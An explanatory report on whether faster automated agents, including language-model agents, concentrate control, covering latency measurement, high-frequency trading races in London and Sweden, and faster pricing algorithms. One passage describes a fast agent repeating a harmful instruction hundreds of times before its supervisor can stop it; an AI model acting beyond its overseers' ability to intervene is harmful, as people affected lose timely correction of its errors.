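# Speed advantages among AI agents and whether they concentrate control

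## What does it mean for one automated agent to be faster than another?

An automated agent is a computer program that takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving each step. Trading firms have run simple agents for decades. More recently, firms and private users have begun running agents based on large language models, which are programs that are trained on text and can write messages, code and instructions to other software. An agent's operator is the firm, state or person that runs it and receives what it gains. Agents run by different operators often compete for the same thing, such as a share on sale at an out-of-date price or the last seat on a flight. A race is a contest in which several agents try to do the same thing and the first to do it gets most or all of the gain.

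An agent's latency is the time it takes to respond after receiving information. An agent has a speed advantage when its latency is lower than a rival's in the same contest. Whether such advantages matter beyond that contest, and can give a few operators lasting power over others, depends on much more than latency.

### Where the time goes

Suppose an agent buys spare parts for a factory and should place an order when a supplier cuts its price. News of the cut first has to reach the agent. A language model then reads the news together with the agent's instructions and writes out what to do. The agent may also check stock levels or a second supplier. Its order then travels over a network and waits for the supplier's system to accept it. An operator can shorten only some of these steps.

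Inference, which means running a trained model to produce an output, has two phases in a language model. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the model processes its input tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, then generates its output one token at a time. Output length therefore strongly affects the delay, and reasoning models are slow mainly because they write out long intermediate working before they answer. Long inputs also add delay. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Epoch AI estimates from a fitted curve that the wait for the first token is 2.34 seconds with about 50,000 input tokens and 15.14 seconds with about 850,000.

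*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models the inference time of an agent as a sum:

inference time = φ + o / ρ

Here φ is the time to the first token in seconds, o is the number of tokens in the output, and ρ is the number of tokens the model writes per second. A model with φ = 2 that writes 500 tokens at 100 per second needs 2 + 5 = 7 seconds. Each tool, such as a web search or a database query, adds its latency multiplied by the number of calls to it. Two searches of one second each bring the total to 9 seconds.

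In this formula, φ includes network transmission, authentication and time in a queue as well as the time spent processing the input, according to *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), an Internet-Draft that has since expired. Processing the input takes up most of the wait when prompts are short and servers are quiet, but the queue may take up most of it when servers are busy. Two operators who use the same model can therefore have quite different latencies.

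In the usual loop, as *SPORK* (2026) describes it, the model reasons, writes a tool call, waits for the result, reads it and resumes. Most agents repeat this loop many times in one task. How the time divides between these steps varies too much for a general figure to be useful. Tools took 16 to 37 percent of the total time in the three workloads in *SPORK*. Inference took about 60 percent in one web-search test in *JS²* (2026) and almost 100 percent in a coding test. It took 40 to 45 percent in *AgentCgroup* (2026), partly because that total included starting the agent and its software container, which took nearly as long as inference.

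An agent that is fast on average can still lose a race because of one slow tool call. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that 70 percent of tool calls by Anthropic's Claude finished within a second, while the 4.9 percent that ran for more than a minute made up 92 percent of all tool time.

Distance limits how quickly a message can cross a network. In an early version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim describe how microwave links made a new cable between market centres obsolete by cutting the round-trip time slightly further.

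An action does not take effect as soon as it arrives. At an exchange, it passes through a gateway before it reaches the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives typical rates for its own system of about 8,000 requests per millisecond at the entrance to the gateway and about 300 where matching starts. In a sudden burst, the excess requests have to queue. Requests can also change order on the way to the matching engine. In about 4 percent of the London trading races that Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) studied in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, the winning message had reached the exchange slightly later than the first losing one.

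### From microseconds to minutes

A common public measure of speed for commercial language models is the time to first answer token. Artificial Analysis, a company that times these models from outside, defines it in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* as the time from sending a request to receiving the first token of the answer itself, which includes network delay and any intermediate working by a reasoning model. Its *LLM Leaderboard* lists this time for current models, along with the minutes of inference each needs for a test task. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a smaller set of direct timings, from 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and 30 calls to public web addresses that stood in for tools.

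| Interval | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest reaction to market data that the exchange's equipment permits | 2.8 microseconds | Deutsche Börse |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser in a London trading race | 5 to 10 microseconds | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Microwave round trip between market centres | 8.5 milliseconds | *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* |
| First answer token, quickest model listed | 0.19 seconds | Artificial Analysis |
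| Tool call, median | 0.97 seconds | *Held While Waiting* |
| Call to Claude Haiku 4.5, median | 4.23 seconds | *Held While Waiting* |
| First answer token, slowest model listed | 337 seconds | Artificial Analysis |
| Inference for one test task | 1.6 to 63.5 minutes | Artificial Analysis |

No language model in the table could compete in a London trading race. The fastest takes 0.19 seconds to begin answering, which is at least 19,000 times the usual winning margin. The programs that compete in those races are much simpler, and some are built directly into hardware. Language-model agents compete on tasks where seconds or minutes matter, so a lead of ten microseconds gives them no advantage.

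### Latency and action age

Latency alone does not tell how out of date an action is when it lands. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, keep two quantities apart in RealtimeBench, a set of video-game tests in which the game runs on while a model decides. They record when the agent observes the game, when the response comes back, and when the game applies the action. Then

L = response time − observation time

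A = application time − observation time

L is the response latency and A is the action age. Their difference, A − L, is the time a finished decision waits before taking effect.

One of their examples comes from the game Snake, in which the snake moves once every 667 milliseconds. A left turn is safe when the model observes the game, but the model takes 824 milliseconds to respond. The snake moves again before the turn takes effect, and the late turn steers it into a fatal obstacle. If the observation fell exactly at the start of a move, L was 824 milliseconds and A was about 1,334 milliseconds, the length of two moves.

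The action age determines the outcome because an action affects the world as it is when the action lands. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this through the reward an agent receives. In a static task, such as a mathematics problem, the reward depends on the action and on what the agent knew when it began. In a moving environment, it depends on the action and on the state of the environment once inference has finished, so an action that was right two seconds ago may now be a mistake. The paper's formula counts only inference delay, so the action age of Pan and colleagues is the better measure wherever a finished decision has to wait before it is carried out.

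When a system accepts actions only at fixed moments, a small cut in latency can make a large difference or none. In Snake, for example, agents with latencies of 700 and 1,300 milliseconds, measured from the start of a move, both act at the second move, so the faster one gains nothing. An agent with a latency of 650 milliseconds acts one full move before both.

Even the action age A omits the time that data takes to reach the agent, because it is measured from the moment the agent observes a price. An operator with a slow data feed can therefore have low latency and a low action age but still have stale information.

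### Faster than whom?

If two rival agents both halve their latency, neither gains a speed advantage over the other, and the same one still wins. But both are now faster relative to the changing world, so they act on fresher information, which may benefit their operators and the people they deal with. Both are also faster relative to the people who supervise them.

The three comparisons can produce very different results for the same agents. For the most active products on Eurex, Deutsche Börse's derivatives market, around ten participants react within 43 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of the minimum time that the equipment permits. Each is far faster than any human trader but can gain almost no further speed advantage over the others. By contrast, an agent that takes ten minutes to answer an email has a large speed advantage if its rivals all take a day.

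An agent's speed relative to its supervisors matters most when something goes wrong, even if the agent has no rival. Pan and colleagues warn that a fast agent can apply a harmful instruction repeatedly before a person intervenes. If an agent acts every half second and its supervisor needs two minutes to notice the error and stop it, the agent will have taken 240 actions.

### Speed and volume

Latency is also different from throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time. Companies that run language models can raise throughput by processing many requests together, which uses the hardware more efficiently but doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner. Kang and colleagues cite serving software that raises throughput about 6.4 times but was not designed to cut the latency of a particular task. Artificial Analysis measures both by giving a system more and more simultaneous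 requests until its total output stops rising, and recording the time for each request as well as the total output.

An operator can increase throughput by running more agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's speed as part of its quality, and the number of agents an operator can deploy as a separate source of advantage. A thousand agents can enter a thousand contests at once, but they can answer a single question faster than one agent only if some steps of the work do not depend on one another. *SPORK* found that in two common sets of test tasks, an agent could run only 15 to 25 percent of its tool calls alongside the preceding call.

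### From winning a contest to holding control

Decision power is the ability to settle an outcome, or to narrow others' choices, before they can respond. A speed advantage gives an agent decision power only if the contest rewards arriving first and the result lasts. For example, a buyer who orders first gains little decision power if the seller can cancel the order within the hour and sell to somebody else.

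Concentration is the degree to which a few operators hold most of the wins, revenue or decisions in a system. The simplest measure adds up the shares of the largest few, and Aquilina and colleagues report the shares of the top three and top six trading firms in this way. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index takes every share into account. It squares each percentage share and adds up the squares, so that large shares weigh more than in proportion. If three operators win 50, 30 and 20 percent of the contests, the index is

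50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

A single operator with everything would score 10,000, and a hundred operators with one percent each would score 100. If the shares were 40, 40 and 20 percent instead, the top two would still hold 80 percent, but the index would fall to 3,600 because no one operator stands out as much.

Both measures depend on what one counts. An operator that wins half the contests may earn much less than half the money if it wins the small ones. Ten agents run by one operator have to count as one competitor, or the system will look more open than it is.

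A measure of concentration taken at a single date also does not show whether a lead will last. An index could be 3,800 every year with the same leader throughout or a new leader each year. A lead is entrenched if it lasts because holding it provides the money, access or rule-making power to renew it. Sharp and colleagues describe one way this could happen with AI agents. A dominant firm could use its private data to make better agents, which would attract more users, who would generate more data. They present this as a risk, not as something they have measured, and add that cheaper and more widely available agents could help new firms enter.

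The worry that fast agents concentrate control thus contains three claims, and the evidence for each looks different.

- *Speed wins contests.* To test this, one varies the latency of otherwise similar agents in the same contest and sees whether the results follow.
- *A few operators win most of the contests.* This takes a count of wins across a whole system, by operator.
- *Those operators gain lasting control over others.* Here one has to follow the same operators over years, to see whether their gains pay for the next lead and whether other people lose the ability to refuse, to leave or to undo what the winners have done.

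None of these follows from the one before it. Speed may decide every race while the wins are spread across fifty equally fast firms. Six firms may win nearly everything but swap rankings each year, or win too little money to limit anyone else's choices. An operator with slow agents may also hold lasting control, for instance by owning the system that decides whose order comes first.

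## Why do a few firms win most of the speed races in financial markets?

Stock exchanges record who acted and when, often to the microsecond, so they are a good place to test whether speed wins contests and whether a few operators win most of them. High-frequency trading is automated trading in which firms compete on reaction times of microseconds to milliseconds. In many of these races, firms compete to accept offers to buy or sell at prices that the latest news has just made too high or too low.

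### How a stale quote starts a race

A firm that supplies liquidity keeps two offers open on an exchange, one to buy a share and one to sell it at a slightly higher price. These offers are its quotes, and the gap between their prices is the bid-ask spread. An investor who wants to trade at once accepts one of the quotes and pays the firm half the spread. For example, if a share is worth 100 cents and the firm offers to buy at 99 and sell at 101, it earns 1 cent on each share it trades.

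Suppose news now raises the share's value to 110 cents. The offer to sell at 101 has become a stale quote, meaning it no longer reflects the latest news but its owner has not yet withdrawn it. Anyone who buys at 101 gains 9 cents at the owner's expense. The owner sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms send messages to accept it, which traders call sniping. The exchange processes messages about a share one at a time in order of arrival, so the first message succeeds and the rest fail.

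Firms don't need private information to race. Aquilina and colleagues give the example of a Chicago-traded futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When its price moves far enough, firms around the world race for stale quotes in the funds and futures that track the same or similar indices. More simply, when a share trades in several places, a price change in one makes the quotes in all the others stale. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and used identical equipment, one firm's message would still come first.

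### How many firms can afford to race?

Budish, Cramton and Shim turned this story into a model in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. A simplified version needs five quantities:

- *a* is the number of investors who arrive per minute, each to buy or sell one share.
- *b* is the number of times per minute that news changes the share's value.
- *J* is the size of each change.
- *h* is half the bid-ask spread.
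- *N* is the number of equally fast firms.

One of the fast firms posts the quotes and the other N − 1 wait to snipe them. Each firm is equally likely to be first when news arrives, so the owner of the quotes cancels in time only once in every N races. The average earnings per minute, before the cost of the equipment, are then

quoting: a·h − b·(J − h)·(N − 1)/N

sniping: b·(J − h)/N

The two must be equal in equilibrium. If quoting paid better, a sniper would switch and offer investors a narrower spread. If it paid worse, the firm that posts the quotes would rather snipe. Setting them equal gives

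a·h = b·(J − h)

The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is the total prize in the races. *Addendum to Occasional Paper 50* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020) gives the same condition for changes of varying size, but replaces J − h with the average loss on a stale quote.

Suppose nine investors arrive per minute and news moves the value by 10 cents once a minute. Each investor pays h cents, where 9h = 10 − h, so h is 1. Investors therefore pay 9 cents per minute in total, which is also what the races are worth to the firms that compete in them.

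The number of competitors depends on how much speed costs. If connections, equipment and staff cost each firm 3 cents per minute, three firms can cover their costs. The firm that posts the quotes collects 9 cents from investors and loses an average of 6 cents to snipers, so it keeps 3. Each of the two snipers wins a third of the races and also earns 3. A fourth firm would cut everyone's earnings to 2.25 cents, which is less than the cost, so it stays out or another firm leaves. If speed cost only 1 cent, nine firms could cover their costs.

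In this model, a few firms win most races because speed is expensive relative to the prize, even without collusion or special privilege. The firms share the wins equally and make no profit after paying for their equipment. Investors pay the whole cost of the race through the bid-ask spread. But if one firm were always slightly faster than the others, it would win every race, and the others would have no reason to pay for speed.

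### Why the race continues when everyone gets faster

The equation for the prize does not include latency. If all three firms in the example halve their latency, investors still arrive nine times a minute, news still moves the price by 10 cents, and the prize is still 9 cents. But a firm that keeps its old equipment while the others upgrade wins nothing. Each firm therefore has a reason to upgrade, even though the group gains nothing when all of them do.

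Swedish data fit this account. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 high-frequency trading firms from 2010 to 2014. The fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10. The next four started far slower, but by 2014 the top five as a group were almost as fast as the leader. Over the same years, the firms' combined revenue rose slightly, and average revenue per firm showed no clear trend. Each firm traded more but earned less per krona traded.

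### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Most market data omit the losers of a race, because an order that fails does not change the list of open offers. Aquilina and colleagues found the losers in the exchange's message records, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British market regulator, obtained using its legal powers. The records hold about 2.2 billion messages and cover 43 trading days from August to October 2015 for all the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London.

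The researchers counted a race when at least two participants sent messages to trade or cancel in the same share at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The longest gap allowed was the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, plus 29 microseconds for the quickest reaction the researchers observed. They capped this gap at 500 microseconds.

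By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have landed within 500 microseconds of each other. The time between the first successful message and the first failed one averaged 79 microseconds. A day's races in one of these shares lasted a total of 0.043 seconds but accounted for about 22 percent of its trading volume. That share of volume rose to 44 percent when the definition allowed races to last up to 3 milliseconds.

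A few firms won most of these races, but no single firm dominated. The top three won 21, 18 and 15 percent, or about 55 percent together. The next three won about 9 percent each, bringing the top six to 82 percent, and four more won between 2 and 4 percent each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is roughly 1,300, below the 1,667 it would be if six firms split all the wins equally.

The same six firms were also the first to fail in about 85 percent of the races. The second-ranked firm had 18 percent of the wins and 27 percent of the losses. The model predicts this pattern for firms of nearly equal speed, which beat one another by small and partly random margins. Firms that were not close to the fastest rarely entered a race. At about the same time, the head of an American trading firm told one of the researchers that seven firms were in the "lead lap" in the United States.

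Nine weeks of data from 2015 cannot show which firms lead now. Deutsche Börse's 2025 figures suggest that the leading group on its derivatives market is still small, but they give the number of fast participants, not how often each one wins.

### Who pays the winners?

A single race is worth very little. The average FTSE 100 race yielded about £2 in total, or about half a tick per share, where a tick is the smallest amount by which the price can move. A race at the 90th percentile yielded about £7. In about a fifth of races, the winner was still at a loss one second later, usually because the price had not moved far enough to cover the half-spread the winner had paid.

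The sums become substantial because about 71,000 races take place each day across the whole index. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races yield about £60 million a year in British shares. They apply the London relationship between race profits, trading volume and volatility to other stock markets and estimate about $5 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. Their estimate for 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually active, is $7 billion. The British estimate is based on direct measurement at the largest exchange, while the global one assumes that other markets work much as London did in 2015.

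Other traders pay for the races through wider spreads, as in the model. Race profits came to about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of trades made outside races, or £53 on a trade of £1 million. The average half-spread was just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races, for instance with batch auctions, would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17 percent. Some spread would remain, unlike in the worked example, because firms that post quotes also lose money to traders with private information. Aquilina and colleagues consider the cost of the races too small to worry an ordinary household but significant for a large investor.

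The firms that win races are largely different from those that lose money on stale quotes. In the FCA addendum, Aquilina and colleagues divide the top six firms into four that mostly trade against other firms' quotes and two that also post many of their own.

| Share of the total in FTSE 100 races | Four firms that mostly take | Two firms that take and quote | All other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
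| Races won | 54% | 28% | about 20% |
| Volume taken from others' quotes | 57% | 22% | about 20% |
| Volume of quotes cancelled in time | 21% | 61% | about 20% |
| Volume supplied by own quotes | 11% | 31% | 58% |

In about 90 percent of races, a firm took a stale quote, and in the other 10 percent the quote's owner cancelled it in time. Of the volume traded in races, 48 percent came from top-six firms taking quotes from participants outside the top six, 32 percent from top-six firms taking quotes from one another, and only 11 percent from participants outside the top six taking quotes from top-six firms.

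In the original model, fast firms post all the quotes, which does not match these figures, so the addendum adds a version in which slow firms post them. A slow firm never cancels in time, so in the worked example it collects 9 cents a minute from investors and loses all 9 to snipers. It breaks even, which is just enough for it to keep posting. The three fast firms still earn 3 cents each, and the spread is the same. Fast and slow firms can therefore both supply quotes in the same market, as they did in London.

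Speed protects a firm mainly by helping it cancel stale quotes before others trade on them. When their quotes were at stake in a race, the top six firms tried to cancel about 35 percent of the time and the other firms about 8 percent. Once someone traded on a stale quote, the fast firms lost nearly as much as the slow ones, 1.7 basis points of the trade's value compared with 1.9.

### Does a higher speed rank bring in more money?

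The London study shows who wins races, but not what happens to a firm's revenue when its speed changes. Baron and colleagues had five years of trading records for 25 large Swedish shares, which covered every trading venue and named each firm. They calculated each firm's daily revenue as the money from sales minus the cost of purchases, plus the value of any shares left at the close.

The study measured latency using cases where someone accepted a firm's quote and the firm then accepted someone else's quote within a second. It set each firm's latency at the length of time that only one in a thousand of the firm's gaps between these two trades fell below. Latency ranged from 42 microseconds for the firm at the 10th percentile to half a second for the firm at the 90th.

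A firm's speed rank mattered more to its earnings than its latency. Firms outside the fastest five earned about 10,900 kronor a day on average. A place in the top five added about 15,500, and being the fastest added another 24,600. The fastest firm earned about 51,000 kronor a day, nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five. When the calculation included rank, latency in microseconds had no statistically significant effect on earnings.

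The faster firms earned more by trading more, and they did not clearly earn more on each krona traded. This suggests that speed let them reach more opportunities but did not make them better at judging prices. They also earned more relative to the risk they took, so riskier trading does not explain their higher earnings.

The latency measure is imperfect because it depends on time stamps that a data company's servers added after the trade, and because it cannot cover a firm that only posts quotes or only accepts them. Baron and colleagues therefore also counted how often each firm was first in the queue when a price level had just become empty, which does not need time stamps, and found similar results. When they used average reaction times instead, being among the five fastest firms still mattered, but the extra gain from being the fastest was no longer statistically significant.

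Skill could also explain the link between speed rank and revenue, because skilled firms may be both fast and good at trading. The best evidence against this explanation comes from colocation, in which trading firms pay to place their computers next to the exchange's. The Stockholm exchange offered faster colocation connections in March 2011 and again in September 2012, and only some firms became faster as a result. Baron and colleagues compared three firms that rose in the speed ranking with four that fell. Revenue, trading volume and revenue relative to risk all improved more for the firms that rose. Revenue per krona traded also improved more for them, but that difference was not statistically significant.

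They call the result suggestive, since it rests on only seven firms. The firms also chose whether to buy the faster connection. Those that expected to gain most from it may have been more likely to buy it, so a firm picked at random might have gained less.

### Do the leaders stay ahead?

Baron and colleagues also tested whether a firm that did well in one month did well in the next. On average, a firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above the mean was 0.63 standard deviations above it a month later. This is strong evidence that luck alone doesn't explain the results, but it does not show how long a lead lasts. If each month's revenue depended only on the previous month's, about 6 percent of a lead would remain after six months. If some firms were permanently better than others, the monthly figure could be the same, but the lead would not fade.

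Concentration in the industry as a whole hardly changed from 2010 to 2014. On the 10,000-point scale used above, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for revenue stayed between 2,750 and 3,540, with no significant trend. The index for trading volume ranged from 1,860 to 3,040 and fell slightly. These values are not directly comparable with the 1,300 for London, because they cover only high-frequency trading firms and are averages of daily figures that leave out any firm that lost money that day. Both choices tend to raise the index.

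An index could stay stable even if the leading firms changed, so evidence on new firms is important. Baron and colleagues report that new firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the market. An earlier version of their paper found a similar pattern in trading of S&P 500 futures from 2010 to 2012.

An undated abstract of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* focuses on these findings about concentration and entry. The abstract of the 2018 journal version keeps the results on speed rank and colocation, but mentions the others only as support for "many predictions regarding relative latency competition". The figures for persistence, concentration and entry come from the 2017 draft, so they deserve somewhat less weight than the finding that faster firms earn more.

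In the model, only the cost of speed keeps new firms out, but the accounts of five large trading firms suggest that other barriers matter too. Their trading profits were between 27 and 65 percent of trading revenue, whereas the model predicts no profit. Costs that do not vary with the number of trades, such as technology, data and administration, made up only 15 to 30 percent of their total costs. If money were the only obstacle, margins like these should have led more firms to enter and succeed. Baron and colleagues suggest that know-how is harder to buy. Firms guard their methods as trade secrets, and many employees sign agreements not to work for a competitor.

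The Swedish results suggest entrenchment but do not prove it. Over five years, differences between firms persisted, concentration was stable and entrants were weak, but the results do not show that the leaders stayed ahead because they spent their winnings on the next advantage.

### Do fast firms make trading cheaper for everyone else?

Defenders of high-frequency trading usually argue that fast firms also supply liquidity, and the evidence partly supports this. The top six firms in London supplied 42 percent of the volume traded in races, most of it from the two firms that both took liquidity and posted quotes. A firm that can cancel its quotes quickly also takes less risk in posting them, so it can offer a narrower spread.

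It does not necessarily pass the saving on. In Sweden, the five fastest firms kept about 0.5 basis points more than the others on trades in which somebody accepted their quotes. Baron and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better risk management, but it also means that the firms kept at least part of the benefit.

Trading has become much cheaper since computers replaced people on trading floors, but Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. The gains from automation therefore do not show that the later race for speed was worth its cost. Baron and colleagues cite work by Brogaard and Garriott, who found that markets became more liquid when more high-frequency firms competed in them. That finding supports easier entry as much as it supports speed.

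The total cost to other traders seems to be modest. In Sweden, high-frequency firms' combined revenue was 0.11 to 0.43 basis points of the value traded by everybody else, depending on the month, while the half-spread on the same shares was 2 to 6 basis points. Baron and colleagues call the cost surprisingly small, although it rose slightly over the five years.

This measure covers all the firms' earnings, including those from supplying liquidity, whereas the 0.53 basis points in London covers only races. So fast firms can be useful suppliers of liquidity while the races still make trading more expensive. The 17 percent saving estimated for London would come from ending the races, with computers still posting the quotes.

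### How much control does a winner gain?

The winner of a race has decision power over one trade, because it buys the share before the quote's owner can withdraw the quote, and the purchase stands. It cannot stop the owner from posting its next quote with a wider spread or from no longer posting quotes. The winner also does not decide what the share is worth, since the news was public and the price would have moved anyway.

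The winning firms do not control access to the race. An exchange sells the fast connections, which other firms can also buy, and sets the rules that decide whose message comes first. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the few firms that profit have a strong incentive to preserve those rules. Winning races could plausibly lead to lasting influence in this way, but their study measures trading and offers no evidence that the firms have blocked a reform.

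A market can still come to depend on such firms. Baron and colleagues warn that the whole market could become fragile if a dominant firm suffers a technical fault, takes large losses or suddenly stops supplying liquidity. The harm would then come from the firm's size, even if it controlled nobody.

Language-model agents are still thousands of times too slow for these races in late 2026, although a language model can help write the programs that compete in them. The agents are more comparable to the slower trading firms. Some of the Swedish firms took about half a second to react, and Baron and colleagues suggest that firms well behind the fastest use their computers to combine information from news and orders. An agent built on a language model could compete at that kind of work, where judging the price correctly can matter more than acting first.

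## What can an agent gain by reacting faster than its rivals in pricing and bargaining?

In a race for a stale quote, the first firm to arrive takes the whole gain. Shops that compete on price can each make sales without being first. A fast seller can still profit from its speed, because a rival that expects it to respond to every price will set its own price differently.

### How a quick response raises both prices

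Suppose two firms sell similar products and have no costs. Firm 1 charges p1, firm 2 charges p2, and their weekly sales are

q1 = 10 − 2p1 + p2

q2 = 10 − 2p2 + p1

A firm that raises its price by 1 loses two sales, and its rival picks up one of them. Firm 1's profit is p1 × q1. For any given p2, that profit is highest when

p1 = (10 + p2)/4

This is firm 1's best response, and firm 2's has the same form. If both firms set their prices at the same moment and keep them for a week, each price has to be the best response to the other. That happens only when both charge 10/3, or about 3.33. Each firm then earns 22.2.

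Now suppose firm 1 can still change its price only once a week, while firm 2 has software that responds immediately. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will charge (10 + p1)/4. Putting this into the first equation gives firm 1 sales of 12.5 − 1.75p1, so its profit is highest at a price of 3.57. Firm 2 responds with 3.39, and firm 1 earns 22.3 while firm 2 earns 23.0.

Firm 1 raises its price because firm 2 will now follow it part of the way up, so the increase loses firm 1 fewer customers than it would have before. Firm 2 gains more than firm 1 because it sells at a higher price than before while still undercutting firm 1. Both firms gain at buyers' expense. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 44.4 to 42.5.

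The result depends on how much faster firm 2 is. Let α be the share of firm 1's pricing period that is left once firm 2 has responded. If customers arrive evenly over the period, firm 1 charges

p1 = 12.5/(3.75 − α/4)

If firm 1 changes its price every hour and firm 2 every 15 minutes, α is 0.75 and firm 1 charges 3.51. If both can change their prices every 15 minutes, or at any other shared interval, α is zero and both charge 3.33 again.

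Firm 1 has no reason to catch up, because buying the same software would lower its profit from 22.3 to 22.2. In the stock market, by contrast, a firm that falls behind wins nothing and has to upgrade or leave. This example follows the model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019), which shows that firms free to choose how often they reprice will choose different frequencies. Each firm would rather be the faster one, but both prefer different speeds to equal ones.

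### Online retailers that reprice by the hour, day or week

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. The retailers were Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, which they label A to E without revealing which is which.

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Average price of identical products, compared with A |
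|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour, often several times a day | – |
| B | At any hour, but less often than A | 6.6% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The order matches the model, in which the slower firm charges more. To test whether the fast retailers were responding to the slow ones, Brown and MacKay compared weeks when retailer D changed a product's price with weeks when it could have but did not. In the 72 hours after D changed a price, retailer A changed its own price for the same product about 0.8 more times than it otherwise would have, a 13 percent increase. Retailer B made about 0.3 more changes, a 34 percent increase. The extra changes did not begin before D's, which makes it less likely that all three were reacting to the same news about costs or demand.

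The responses took two to three days to show up fully, although A and B could change a price within the hour. Brown and MacKay suggest that the retailers needed time to collect and process their rivals' prices. So the age of a firm's price data can matter as much as how often it can reprice. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) varies the two separately in simulated markets for this reason.

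The price gaps are much larger than the model's simplest version would produce. In the worked example, the slow firm charges only about 5 percent more than the fast one. Brown and MacKay compared packages that differ only in the number of tablets and found no sign that shipping and distribution costs explain the gaps. But they accept that some retailers may have customers who are less sensitive to price. With only five retailers, it is hard to tell how much of a 30 percent gap comes from speed.

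To estimate the overall effect, they fitted a version of the model to the retailers' prices and market shares, then calculated what would happen if all five set prices simultaneously. Compared with that case, the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, and lowered consumer surplus by 4 percent. The fast retailers gained most. These figures depend on the model's accuracy, since nobody observed the same five retailers pricing at equal speed.

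A change in one firm's speed would be better evidence. Brown and MacKay's later work cites a study of petrol stations by Byrne and colleagues, in which a legal settlement stopped one retailer from quickly observing and responding to its rivals' prices. Byrne and colleagues also found that differences in pricing frequency raise prices.

### Adding commitment to speed

So far, firm 2 has only chosen the most profitable response to whatever firm 1 did. It can earn much more if it also commits to a rule in advance. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) analyses a firm that writes a pricing rule into its software and leaves it unchanged for many periods.

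In the worked example, firm 2's most profitable rule of the kind studied is to charge 4.83 as long as firm 1 charges 5.31, and to respond to any other price with (10 + p1)/4, where p1 is firm 1's price. Firm 1 earns 22.3 by charging 5.31. If it charges anything else, firm 2 immediately undercuts it, and the most firm 1 can earn is again 22.3, by charging 3.57. Firm 2 has chosen the two target prices so that firm 1 does no better by charging a different price.

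| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at once | 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| Firm 2 responds instantly | 3.57 | 3.39 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 42.5 |
| Firm 2 responds instantly and is bound by its rule | 5.31 | 4.83 | 22.3 | 27.3 | 24.5 |
| The two firms collude | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Firm 2 earns more under its pricing rule than it would as an equal partner in a cartel, and buyers are slightly worse off than under the cartel. The rule pushes firm 1's price above the cartel price because every customer who finds firm 1 too expensive is a possible customer for firm 2.

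The rule works only if firm 2 is both fast and committed to following it. Once firm 1 is charging 5.31, firm 2 could earn 29.3 by cutting its price to 3.83, which would leave firm 1 with 17.0. If firm 2 were free to do that, firm 1 would expect it and not charge 5.31. Firm 2 also gains little from commitment without speed. If it fixed its price in advance and let firm 1 respond, it would charge 3.57 and earn 22.3, while firm 1 would earn 23.0.

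A firm may need only a moderate speed advantage to gain from reacting faster. In Brown and MacKay's numerical example, a fully committed firm earns more than its share of the cartel profit once it can respond about halfway through its rival's pricing period. But if it responds only after about 60 percent of the period has passed, the slower rival earns more than it does.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The slow firm knows the rule, believes that the fast firm will follow it, and cares only about its profit in the current period. Brown and MacKay relax several of these conditions. If the slow firm also cares about the future, the same outcome remains possible, but so do others. With ten slow rivals instead of one, prices are still 18 percent above the competitive level.

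The slow firm does not have to know that it has a rival. Suppose firm 2 instantly matches whatever price firm 1 charges. Firm 1's sales are then 10 − p1 and its profit is p1 × (10 − p1), which is highest at the cartel price of 5. If firm 1 tries different prices and keeps whichever earns more, it will find that raising its price increases its profit until the price reaches 5. In one of Brown and MacKay's simulations, the fast firm used a similar rule and responded 30 percent of the way into each period. The slow firm's price settled above the competitive level after about 20 periods.

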